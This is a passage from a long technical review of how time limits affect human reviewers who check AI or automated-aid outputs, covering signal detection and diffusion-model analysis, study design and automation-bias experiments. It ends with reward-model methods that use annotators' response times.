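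The exponential curve also fits data from some methods better than others. Dambacher and Hübner found that it fitted their deadline data poorly, because accuracy rose almost in a straight line and didn't clearly level off. When pay was flat, people answered well before the longer deadlines. Analysts should therefore plot d' against the time reviewers took rather than the time they were allowed.

### Why one limit is not enough

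If a study with a single 90-second limit measures a d' of 1.58, the result fits the reviewer in the table, who would reach 2.29 with three minutes. It also fits a reviewer with L = 1.6, t0 = 10 seconds and b = 1/18 per second, who would reach only 1.60. Researchers can't tell from the 90-second result alone whether a longer limit would help a great deal or hardly at all.

Sorting the verdicts from one condition by response time doesn't get around this, because it doesn't recover the curve. In the basic diffusion model, the baseline reviewer is right in 88% of both her fastest and her slowest verdicts, even though greater caution would make her more accurate. Heitz simulated three deadlines with overall accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%. Within each deadline, how accuracy changed with response time depended only on the relative speed of errors. Accuracy rose if errors were faster than correct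 answers, fell if they were slower, and stayed flat if they were equally fast.

Heitz also describes an experiment he ran with Engle in which people identified a central letter among distracting ones under several deadlines between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. On the harder items, people with high and low working-memory capacity were equally poor at the shortest times and equally good at the longest, but accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group. A study with only one deadline could have found a difference in ability or none, depending on the deadline it used.

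### When everyone uses the full time

If participants give nearly every verdict just as time runs out, their response times carry almost no information about caution. Statisticians call such times censored, meaning that the analyst knows only that the decisions would have taken longer without the limit.

If two reviewers have a drift rate of 0.2, but one has a caution of 20 and the other 40, their decisions take 48 and 100 seconds on average at their own pace. If they have only 20 seconds to weigh the evidence and must answer when time runs out, the first reviewer uses all 20 seconds on 86% of outputs and the second on practically all of them. Both get about 81% right. With 40 outputs each, the only sign of their difference in caution would be the first reviewer's five or six early verdicts.

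This problem does not affect sensitivity. Both reviewers have a d' of about 1.79, and if the analyst knows they had 20 seconds to weigh evidence, the formula without boundaries gives v = 1.79/(2√20), or 0.20. Under a limit like this, the analyst can report d', c and perhaps drift, but should estimate caution from a self-paced condition. That estimate describes how the reviewer works without a limit, and she may behave differently with one.

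### Late and missing verdicts

A strict limit produces some late verdicts and some outputs with no verdict. The review software should keep accepting verdicts for a short period after the limit and mark these as late, because a late verdict still shows what the reviewer concluded and how long she took. The main analysis can use only on-time verdicts, with a second analysis that includes the late ones.

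Excluding mistimed answers affects some methods more than others. In Dambacher and Hübner's third experiment, exclusions removed 1.0% of answers under deadlines and 9.4% with response signals. With signals, the excluded answers tended to be too late at short intervals and too early at long ones. An analyst comparing time limits should report exclusions separately for each limit.

A study should report timeouts as a separate figure, as *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* does. That study assigned 400 people to eleven groups with different time limits, and its "miss rate" is the share of trials with no answer in time.

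The analyst can also calculate how much the missing verdicts might change d'. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 bad and 50 good outputs. She runs out of time on 10 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones, and she flags 32 of the remaining 40 bad outputs and 9 of the remaining 45 good ones. Her d' on the outputs she judged is 1.68. Her d' on all 100 would be 0.94 if she would have been wrong on every missing item, and 1.91 if she would have been right on all of them. A difference between two time limits that falls within such a range could come entirely from the timeouts.

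### A design for a review study

Heitz recommends choosing limits that span slightly more than the range of response times in a self-paced pilot. People guess when a limit is too short, and a limit that is too long has no effect. Katsimpokis and colleagues had the latter problem in their second experiment, where few people missed the 1.35-second deadline. For the third, they added a deadline of 0.683 seconds, the 75th percentile of response times under the 1.35-second deadline.

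If most people in a pilot take between one and four minutes, reasonable limits would be 60, 120 and 240 seconds. The reviewer in the table would have a d' of 0.98, 1.94 and 2.42 at those limits, which cover both the steep part of her curve and the part where it levels off. Heitz cites three limits as enough to describe the curve, but the curve has three parameters, so three points can't also test its shape. Many experiments use five to eight limits. Since each extra limit could add hours of work per person in a review study, four may be a good compromise.

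The limit can apply to each output or to a whole batch. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) describes a face-matching experiment in which people saw a queue and a gauge that compared their average speed with a target, so they could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later. This is more like a workplace quota than a countdown on each item is. But if reviewers spend longer on harder items, the effects of time and difficulty are hard to separate, so a study of the time-accuracy curve should set a limit for each output.

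A study should test every time limit on both easy and hard material. Difficulty should mainly change the drift rate, so if the fitted estimate of caution changes instead, the model or the task is probably flawed. If only the errors are made harder to spot, the easy and hard conditions have the same good outputs and therefore the same false-alarm rate. Making the source text longer or more complex makes the good outputs harder to judge as well.

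Each reviewer should work under all the limits, in separate blocks and in an order that varies between people, because bias can develop during a session whether the limits tighten or loosen. In a study by Bindemann and colleagues, 40 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The average limit tightened from 10 seconds to 2 over five blocks for half of them, and loosened from 2 seconds to 10 for the other half. In the last block, both groups leaned toward answering "same person", which is a lean toward approval when the task is to catch impostors. If everyone had started with the longest limit, the analyst might have blamed time pressure for this bias.

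The test set should contain equal numbers of known good and known bad outputs. No reviewer should see the same output twice, since she might remember her first verdict. The analyst can divide the outputs into sets of similar difficulty and rotate the sets across time limits, so that each output appears under every limit, but to different reviewers.

### How many reviewers

The most practical way to choose a sample size is to simulate reviewers, as in a parameter recovery study, and calculate the proportion of simulations in which the planned analysis detects an effect built into the data. That proportion is an estimate of the study's statistical power.

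Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* to compare analyses of accuracy, response time and drift rate. They simulated two groups whose average drift rates were 2.0 and 2.1. Each person made 40 decisions, taking about a second for each. They ran 10,000 experiments for each sample size. To reach 80% power, a study needed about 140 people per group if it compared response times, 115 if it compared accuracy, and 55 if it used the EZ equations to estimate drift rates from both.

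Another simulation compared groups that had the same drift rate but differed in caution. In large samples, testing response times almost always led to the false conclusion that the groups differed in ability. Testing drift rates did not have this problem. If the less cautious group were using a new review tool, an analyst who looked only at speed would wrongly conclude that the tool had improved the reviewers' ability.

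The sample sizes do not apply to review, because the simulated people in each group hardly differed in ability. Their drift rates had a standard deviation of only 0.05 around an average of about 2. If the standard deviation were 0.5, detecting the same difference would take more than 390 people per group, even with perfect measurements of drift.

Testing each reviewer under every time limit removes much of this variation, because the analyst can compare each reviewer with herself. Stafford and colleagues did not simulate such designs, partly because they thought the speed-accuracy trade-off was less likely to differ systematically between conditions when the same people complete all of them. A study of time limits creates those differences deliberately, which makes it even more important to model speed and accuracy together.

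The number of reviewers needed also depends on which part of the curve the study measures. Suppose every reviewer resembles the one in the table and judges 20 good and 20 bad outputs at each limit. By a rough calculation, about seven reviewers would give 80% power to detect the gain in d' from 90 to 180 seconds. Detecting the much smaller gain from 180 to 600 seconds would take about 100 reviewers, each spending up to six hours and forty minutes on the 600-second condition alone. Both numbers would rise if reviewers differed in how much they gained from extra time, so the simulation should include that variation and the expected timeouts.

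## What time pressure changed in experiments

Most experiments on time pressure give people only seconds per item. The simplest ones involve no AI advice, so any change in the verdicts comes from time pressure alone.

### Headlines against a countdown

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 people in the United States whether news headlines were accurate. Each person judged 16 true and 16 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Half worked at their own pace, while the other half had a six-second countdown for each headline and lost that headline's bonus if they missed it. In a pilot with no time limit, the median response took 6.9 seconds.

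Accuracy was 72.7% without the countdown and 69.6% with it. Sensitivity, d', was 1.44 without it and 1.17 with it, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.34. Sultan and colleagues treat true headlines as the signal. If false headlines are the signal instead, d' is the same and c is −0.39 without the countdown and −0.34 with it. Both groups leaned toward flagging, and the small difference in c could be due to chance. These estimates imply that a typical participant flagged about 87% of false headlines and 37% of true ones without the countdown, and 82% and 40% with it.

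Those figures are for headlines that participants did not recognize. Participants were far more likely to call a headline true when they said they had seen it before. Their c for these headlines was about 1.1 without the countdown and 1.0 with it, which is a strong bias toward approval, and they were also worse at telling true from false. But they were asked about familiarity after giving their verdict, so some may have judged a headline familiar because they had just called it true. Participants also more readily accepted headlines that suited their politics, and the countdown did not change this.

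### Less ability or less caution

A lower d' under a time limit can mean that people extracted less information from each second of reading (a lower drift rate) or that they stopped sooner (less caution). In the simple diffusion model with no bias, a d' of 1.44 requires the product of drift rate and caution to be 1.18, and a d' of 1.17 requires it to be 0.95. A 19% drop in either one would account for the whole difference, but the drop in caution would make the average decision about a third shorter, while the drop in drift rate would make it about 4% longer.

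Participants gave 98% of their verdicts within the six seconds, although more than half of the pilot responses had taken longer. They must have sped up, so a lower drift rate alone can't explain the results. Lower caution is the obvious possible reason, but people may also have read faster, and hurried reading could have lowered the drift rate too. Sultan and colleagues did not fit a diffusion model but suggest doing so as a next step.

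Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, did fit one to similar-looking data. They showed images of single white blood cells to 37 students and 19 pathologists, who decided whether each cell was a "blast", a type of abnormal cell associated with acute leukemia. For ground truth, they used only images on which three specialists agreed. In some blocks they asked for accuracy and allowed five seconds, and in others they asked for speed and allowed one second.

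| Group | d' with 5 s | d' with 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Pathologists with less training | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| Pathologists with more training | 2.73 | 2.50 |

The students' d' fell by almost as much as it did in the headline experiment. The pathologists' d' fell by similar amounts, but each group had ten or fewer people, so Trueblood and colleagues could not rule out chance. Criteria did not clearly change in any group. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that hurrying had made the students less able.

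In the diffusion model fits, most of the change under time pressure was in caution, for both students and pathologists. This result is more convincing because Trueblood and colleagues fitted the speed and accuracy blocks separately, which left the drift rates free to differ between them. However, the model fitted the slowest responses poorly, and the pathologists made so few errors on easy images in the accuracy blocks that the fit for those blocks used only the hard images.

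Lower caution therefore probably explains at least part of the lower d' in the headline experiment. But a headline takes some time to read, while a cell image can be taken in at a glance, so the share due to caution may well differ between the two tasks.

### Limiting the reading instead of the verdict

A time limit can also work by removing the material before the person has finished with it. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 students three news items a day for two weeks, shortly after the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau had published them. Each student saw the original, an AI paraphrase, or a version into which GPT-4 had inserted misinformation. On about half of the occasions, chosen at random, the item disappeared after seven seconds. The students could then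 take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

Students rated false items 1.09 points lower than true ones when they had no time limit, and 0.82 points lower when they had only seven seconds to read them. Most of the change came from false items, whose ratings rose by 0.22 points under the limit. Ratings of true items fell by 0.06 points, which could be chance.

The students had no deadline for their answers, so pressure to respond can't explain the smaller gap. The gap may have shrunk because they read too little, or because they had to rate the item from memory. Without the limit, the item stayed on the screen beside the questions. An experiment in which the item always disappears, either after seven seconds or when the student chooses, would distinguish between these explanations.

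Sultan and colleagues found that a countdown made people less accurate on both true and false headlines, while Shevchenko and colleagues found lower accuracy only on false ones. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, as described by Sultan and colleagues, time to reconsider mainly reduced belief in false news. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. If d' falls by 0.26 and people also shift 0.13 toward approval, they approve true headlines as often as before, so the harm appears only for false ones. Sultan and colleagues' 95% interval for that shift runs from −0.02 to 0.13, so a shift of this size is only just compatible with their data.

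### Following a reliable aid

Someone using an automated decision aid sees its recommended verdict while deciding whether to accept or reject it, just as a reviewer sees the AI's answer. For oversight, the signal is wrong advice, so accepting it is a miss and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm.

Rice and Keller (2009) reported that time pressure can improve performance with a good aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) reports that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure they complied more, and their performance equaled or exceeded the aid's. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find and saw less benefit with easy ones, where people presumably need less help. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports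 that people in a simulated drone task also depended more on the aid when hurried, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable.

These results are good for accuracy but bad for oversight. Suppose a reviewer follows the aid on some items without checking them and judges the rest herself with 70% accuracy, and that time pressure raises the unchecked share from 30% to 60%.

| Items not checked | Percent correct, aid 95% reliable | Percent correct, aid 60% reliable | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
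|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77.5 | 67 | 49% | 21% |
| 60% | 85 | 64 | 28% | 12% |

With the better aid, her accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but her hit rate on the aid's errors falls by almost half. Her criterion c rises from 0.42 to 0.88, and her sensitivity d' drops from 0.78 to 0.59. A company that wants correct decisions might welcome the change, even though she is now much less useful for catching the aid's mistakes.

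In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time showed its result as a green or red circle. Detection was better with ten seconds. The aid, which was no better than the participants themselves, made performance worse overall.

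Participants had to move the mouse over an image to uncover it, so Rieger and colleagues could measure how much of it they searched. When given five seconds, people uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. This is expected if people stop searching at the first find, because time pressure then mainly shortens the searches that find nothing. It is also direct evidence that people stopped early, so caution does not have to be inferred from response times.

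### Pathologists and an unreliable AI

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology experts on a task they do at work. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made many mistakes on the others.

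Even so, the AI helped on average. Without the countdown, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had the AI's estimate. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the cases where an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. They found 38 cases among 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it.

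Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but did make it more severe, because the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Both conclusions rest on few cases. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in frequency is about four percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10%. The errors also varied so much that a gap of eight points between two sets of nineteen cases could be chance.

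The 7% also isn't a miss rate, because its denominator includes estimates for which the AI was right and the expert had nothing to catch. The share of wrong advice that misled an expert who had been right must be higher. But some of the 38 cases might have happened without the AI, because someone who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes land on different sides of 25%. A group that worked alone in both rounds would have shown how often this happens.

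Reliance on the AI also rose under the countdown. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance between an expert's unaided and aided estimates by that distance plus the distance from the aided estimate to the AI's. An expert who first says 20%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 40% scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a fuller analysis, gives 0.48 and 0.54, and links greater confidence in unaided estimates to slightly less reliance.

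This measure counts any movement as reliance, even movement away from the AI. If the same expert had settled on 10%, she would have scored 0.17. If estimates varied more under time pressure, the average score would therefore rise even if nobody trusted the AI more. Keeping the direction of each change would remove this ambiguity.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

Rosbach and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey as a case where people instead relied less on an aid when time was short. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Less time hurt performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but hurt only the people without an aid when the advice came afterward.

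Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. This conflicts with Rice and Keller's result, so a reliable aid and a short deadline are not enough to guarantee a benefit. Whether people inspect before or after they receive advice may matter more, but the evidence for this comes from comparing two separate experiments.

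*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared both orders within the same experiments. Participants used a set of rules to choose a medicine for each imaginary alien based on its symptoms. Some saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation before answering, some saw them only after giving a first answer, some got no help, and some got a mixture. Time pressure came from one timer for the session and another for each puzzle.

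In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes, either with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people overrelied more (accepted more wrong recommendations) when the recommendation came first than with the other kinds of help, and they also answered faster. Swaroop and colleagues did not see these differences among people without time pressure. How much someone overrelied in the first half of the session also predicted how much they overrelied in the second half.

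Asking people to answer before they see advice is not a complete remedy. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on that advice, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

In the smaller experiment, 159 participants did four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without a timer. Their behavior changed when they first came under time pressure and stayed much the same after the timer was removed. A study that tests each reviewer under several time limits could therefore underestimate the effect of the limits, because habits from a short limit persist under a longer one. Varying the order spreads this problem across conditions but doesn't remove it. Comparing only each person's first block is a way to check for it, but leaves out most of the data.

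Explaining the advice better may not compensate for lost time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Making the automation more transparent improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure, perhaps because people also need time to take in the extra information. Results were more mixed in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), which used bonuses, penalties and a bonus tied to a time limit to create pressure. Pressure improved people's reliance on AI advice in some conditions and worsened it in others, and explanations sometimes offset the harm.

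### How advice enters a decision

These experiments measure how often people follow advice, but not how the advice affects them while they are deciding. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues studied this in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, using a simplified air traffic control task. Participants saw two aircraft on crossing paths and had eight seconds to decide whether they would come too close. In half of the blocks, a label beside each aircraft showed the judgment of an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. Only 24 people took part, but each made 2,400 decisions.

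The model is a race between two accumulators, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Within each decision, evidence grows at a constant rate, which varies from trial to trial. Advice can speed up the accumulator for the answer it recommends (excitation) or slow down the accumulator for the other answer (inhibition).

An invented example shows how to tell them apart. Suppose two aircraft are in conflict. Without advice, evidence grows at an average of 0.5 per second toward "conflict" and 0.3 toward "no conflict". Each rate has a standard deviation of 0.15, and both thresholds are 1. Advice changes one rate by 0.1. The last column shows how long the "conflict" accumulator takes to reach its threshold at its average rate.

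| Advice | Effect | Rate toward "conflict" | Rate toward "no conflict" | Percent correct | Time to "conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 83 | 2.0 s |
| Correct | Excitation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 92 | 1.7 s |
| Correct | Inhibition | 0.5 | 0.2 | 92 | 2.0 s |
| Wrong | Excitation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 68 | 2.0 s |
| Wrong | Inhibition | 0.4 | 0.3 | 68 | 2.5 s |

Accuracy is the same for excitation and inhibition because it depends only on the difference between the rates, but decision times differ. With excitation, correct advice speeds up decisions, while with inhibition, wrong advice slows them down.

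The participants' responses suggested inhibition. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 89% to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it to 73%. Their correct responses took 2.08 seconds with correct advice and 2.03 seconds on matching trials without an aid, so correct advice did not make them faster. When they overruled wrong advice, they took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on the matching trials. The fitted model contained a strong inhibition effect and a weak excitation effect, and the aid hardly changed participants' thresholds.

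Overall, participants were right about 92% of the time with the aid, slightly more often than the aid or the person alone. With wrong advice as the signal, their hit rate was 73% and their false-alarm rate was 6%, so d' was about 2.2 and c was about 0.5. If they had ignored the aid and kept their unaided accuracy, d' would have been about 2.5 and c would have been zero. As overseers, they were affected by the aid mainly through a shift toward approval.

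Excitation is the more worrying mechanism for oversight. If it is strong enough, the recommended answer can reach its threshold before the person has taken in anything about the aircraft. Inhibition can't trigger a response by itself, because the accumulator for the recommended answer still needs evidence from the task. In line with this, participants with stronger inhibition gained more accuracy from the aid, while those with stronger excitation lost more accuracy when the aid was wrong.

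The analysis may exaggerate the difference because it gave each participant a single non-decision time for all conditions, so the model could not separately account for the time people spent reading the aid's label. If reading the label took about a tenth of a second, it would hide some of the time that excitation saved and make inhibition appear to slow people more than it did. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because wrong advice slowed people by almost half a second and correct advice slowed them by a twentieth of a second.

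The participants also had good reason to be careful, because the penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting correct advice. They did not know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice would bring a substantially larger penalty. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, later compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice (excitation), and people who trusted the aid more tended to do this more. In their 2026 guide to these models, Strickland and colleagues report that people generally rely mostly on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

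None of these experiments varied time pressure, but the model implies that a short limit would cut off some correct rejections of wrong advice, because an inhibited response takes longer. In the invented example, a limit of 2.2 seconds leaves time for the correct answer at its average rate when there is no advice, but not when wrong advice slows it to 2.5 seconds. With a very reliable aid, excitation would speed people up, so they would meet the limit more easily but check less. The behavior of Rice and Keller's participants was broadly consistent with this, although nobody has fitted the model to their data.

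### Advice as a head start

Advice might instead act before the person has looked at anything, by moving the starting point toward the recommended answer. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a similar idea in words, treating an AI's answer as an anchor from which people adjust if they have the time and know enough to prefer another answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the paper, people with more time moved further from the AI's answer toward their own knowledge.

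As in the diffusion model, a head start matters less in longer decisions, while the effect of a change in accumulation rates does not fade. Suppose wrong advice gives "no conflict" a head start of 0.2 in the invented race but doesn't change the rates, so that the person is right 70% of the time. If she doubles both thresholds and takes twice as long, she is right 77% of the time, and with still higher thresholds she would approach the 83% she gets without advice. If the advice had instead changed the rates, through excitation or inhibition, she would be right 68% of the time after doubling the thresholds.

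*Under Pressure* (Van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, provides some evidence that advice gives agreement a head start. Seventy-four people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right 60% or 80% of the time. In a diffusion model, the advice mainly shifted the starting point toward agreement, and the shift was larger when the advice was more accurate and when time was short. The source also mattered. With enough time, people shifted away from the less accurate AI's advice. Time pressure weakened this aversion but did not make people rely more on the more accurate AI.

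Trueblood and colleagues found a similar shift with a simpler form of advice. Before some of the images in their cell experiment, a red dot indicated that the next cell was probably a blast, which was true 65% of the time. The dot moved the starting point slightly toward "blast" for both students and pathologists. The signal detection criterion showed at most a marginal change for students and none for pathologists. It is calculated from response counts alone, so the effect was largely undetectable without response times.

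Strickland and colleagues tested for a head start in the aircraft data after a reviewer suggested that people might process the advice before the aircraft. They let the thresholds change with the recommendation, which is mathematically equivalent to a head start, and found no support for one. The two sets of results may both be right. The red dot appeared and vanished before the image did, so people could use it only to form an expectation. The aircraft label stayed on the screen beside the information people needed, so it could influence them throughout the decision. Most AI outputs also stay on the screen while people decide.

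The choice of model may matter too. The standard diffusion model has one quantity that moves toward one answer and away from the other, so it can't separate excitation from inhibition. Fitting both kinds of model to the same data, from an experiment that varies time pressure and the reliability of the advice, would be a fairer test than comparing a student thesis on patterns with a study of aircraft.

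The source of advice can also affect how cautiously people decide. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), people looked for fractures in X-ray images with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human. They took longer and set higher decision thresholds when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. A tight time limit would leave less room for that extra caution, which may partly explain why time pressure weakened the aversion to poor AI advice in van Rossum's thesis.

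### From seconds to minutes

The most consistent result is that time pressure lowers accuracy. Where researchers calculated d' for people working alone, it fell while c barely changed. When advice is on the screen, people often rely on it more under time pressure, but the luggage-screening experiments are a clear exception. Whether the extra reliance improves decisions depends mainly on whether the aid is better than the person. People also seem to draw evidence directly from a very reliable aid, but use a less reliable one mostly to hold back the answer it advises against.

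We can be much less certain that any of these findings apply to someone who has three minutes to check an AI's answer. In the experiments with a fixed time per item, the longest limit was 25 seconds, and that was the low-pressure condition. People spent an average of 29 to 49 seconds on Benk and Miller's word puzzles, but they worked at their own pace.

In most of the short tasks, all the evidence is on the screen from the start, and people in a hurry lose accuracy because they weigh it for less time. In a long review, reviewers spend most of their time finding the evidence, and a hurried reviewer may never open the passage that contradicts the answer. The luggage task with the mouse comes closest to this, but its whole image fit on one screen.

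The limits also differ in severity. Six seconds is 87% of the median time in the headline pilot, while three minutes is about a fifth of the time most people would need to read a 5,000-token text once. A reviewer can meet the six-second limit by hurrying slightly, but under the three-minute limit she has to choose what to read, and the AI's answer may influence that choice. If it cites one paragraph, she will probably look there first. Modeling the advice as a head start or a change in accumulation rates does not capture this effect on which evidence she sees.

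The effects of advice could therefore be weaker or stronger in a long review than in a quick decision. A head start from advice may matter in a one-second decision, but it should have largely worn off after three minutes of reading. But advice that keeps slowing the reviewer's accumulation of evidence against it, or keeps sending the reviewer to the wrong page, would do as much harm in the third minute as in the first.

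Trueblood and colleagues cite one result on a timescale relevant to human oversight. When technologists screening cell slides with an automated system spent 3.7 minutes per slide instead of 5, the rate of abnormal findings fell from 10.4% to 8.3% and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Both changes could come from lower sensitivity or from a stronger bias toward calling slides normal, and we can't calculate how much each contributed without the false-alarm rates.

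## Using annotators' response times to train reward models

Reward models in RLHF often learn from comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Several recent methods also use annotators' response times, on the theory that a fast choice reflects a strong preference.

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice. If two outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, the annotator picks the first with probability

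P(first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices annotators made as probable as possible.

A single choice shows which output an annotator prefers but little about how strongly. Knowing the strength of a preference is useful because it helps predict other preferences. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank*, if people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they should prefer B to C, and a reward model can learn this without a direct comparison of B and C.

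### From choices and times to a reward difference

Most of these methods use the simple diffusion model and equate the drift rate, here called m, with the reward difference. Evidence starts at zero, and the annotator picks the first output if it reaches k first and the second if it reaches −k first, so her caution, a, is 2k. Let Y be +1 for the first output and −1 for the second, T be the decision time, and E be the average over many repetitions.

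With the noise set to 1, the probability of picking the first output is 1/(1 + exp(−2km)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of 2km, so an analyst who ignores the times is back to Bradley-Terry. Subtracting the probability of the second output from that of the first gives the average choice,

E[Y] = tanh(km).

The average time follows from where the evidence ends up. It drifts by m per second and the noise averages out, so its average position at the moment of choice is m × E[T]. But it always stops at k or −k, so its average final position is also k × E[Y]. Setting these equal gives

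E[T] = (k/m) tanh(km)

E[Y]/E[T] = m/k.

Dividing the average choice by the average time therefore gives the reward difference relative to the annotator's caution. The table shows an invented annotator with k = 5, the same caution as the baseline reviewer in earlier examples.

| Reward difference, m | Preferred output chosen | Mean decision time | E[Y]/E[T] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 19.0 s | 0.04 |
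| 0.6 | 99.8% | 8.3 s | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 99.999% | 4.2 s | 0.24 |

When two outputs differ in reward by 0.6, the annotator picks the lower-reward one about once in 400 choices, and when they differ by 1.2 she almost never does. Telling these two cases apart from choices alone would take more than a thousand repetitions, but her mean response time is twice as long in the first case. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shopper who skips nearly every product. A slow skip suggests that the shopper was tempted, which the skip alone doesn't show.

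### Methods tested on simulated times

Li and colleagues studied linear bandits, in which a learner tries to find the best of several options by asking a person to compare pairs. They assume an option's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. For each pair, their method divides the average choice by the average decision time, and estimates the weights from these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

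The experiments used three datasets of food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. A diffusion model fitted to each participant simulated new choices and response times, and the learner had a fixed amount of the simulated person's time. Adding response times consistently made the learner less likely to settle on the wrong option. The benefit came mainly from strong preferences, where choices are nearly always the same and answers take little time. For weak preferences, response times added little but did no harm. The simulated people followed the diffusion model exactly, so these results don't show how well the method works when real people depart from it.

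Computing Li and colleagues' ratio requires several choices about the same pair, but annotators often judge each pair only once. A single response time is weak evidence of the reward difference because response times vary widely. If the difference rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the invented annotator's mean time falls from 19 to 12 seconds, but the standard deviations are 15 and 8 seconds.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by training a second model, t(X), to predict the average time for a pair X. The simplest way to use it, with k = 1, is to choose the reward differences r(X) that minimize the average of (Y − r(X)t(X))². But errors in the predicted times then distort the rewards. They instead minimize the average of

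(Y − (T − t(X))r₀(X) − r(X)t(X))²,

where r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from choices alone. If t(X) is slightly too high, the two terms that contain it change by nearly opposite amounts, so most of the error cancels. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the choice-only method can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while theirs grows much more slowly.

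All the choices and response times were simulated, including those in the test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, which used an existing scoring model in place of people's preferences. In a separate simulation with k = 2.5, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with the simple time-based method and 10.1 with the corrected one. The reward lost by acting on those estimates was 0.38, 0.32 and 0.31 respectively, so most of the practical gain came from using response times at all.

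### Methods tested on people's times

Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the response times. Their method, ResponseRank, groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model learns to match both the choices and this ranking, assigning larger reward differences to faster choices. A comparison that is alone in its group contributes the same as it would under Bradley-Terry.

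In simulations with response times generated by a diffusion model and annotators who worked at different speeds, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley-Terry, which ignores response times. When Kaufmann and colleagues put all the annotators into one group, ResponseRank's accuracy fell to 69.9%, below that of Bradley-Terry.

They then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI-written responses, using the actual time each annotation took. They grouped comparisons by annotator and by eight ranges of text length. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, these models averaged 47.2, no better than the 47.7 for ResponseRank with random rankings. Bradley-Terry averaged 52.6.

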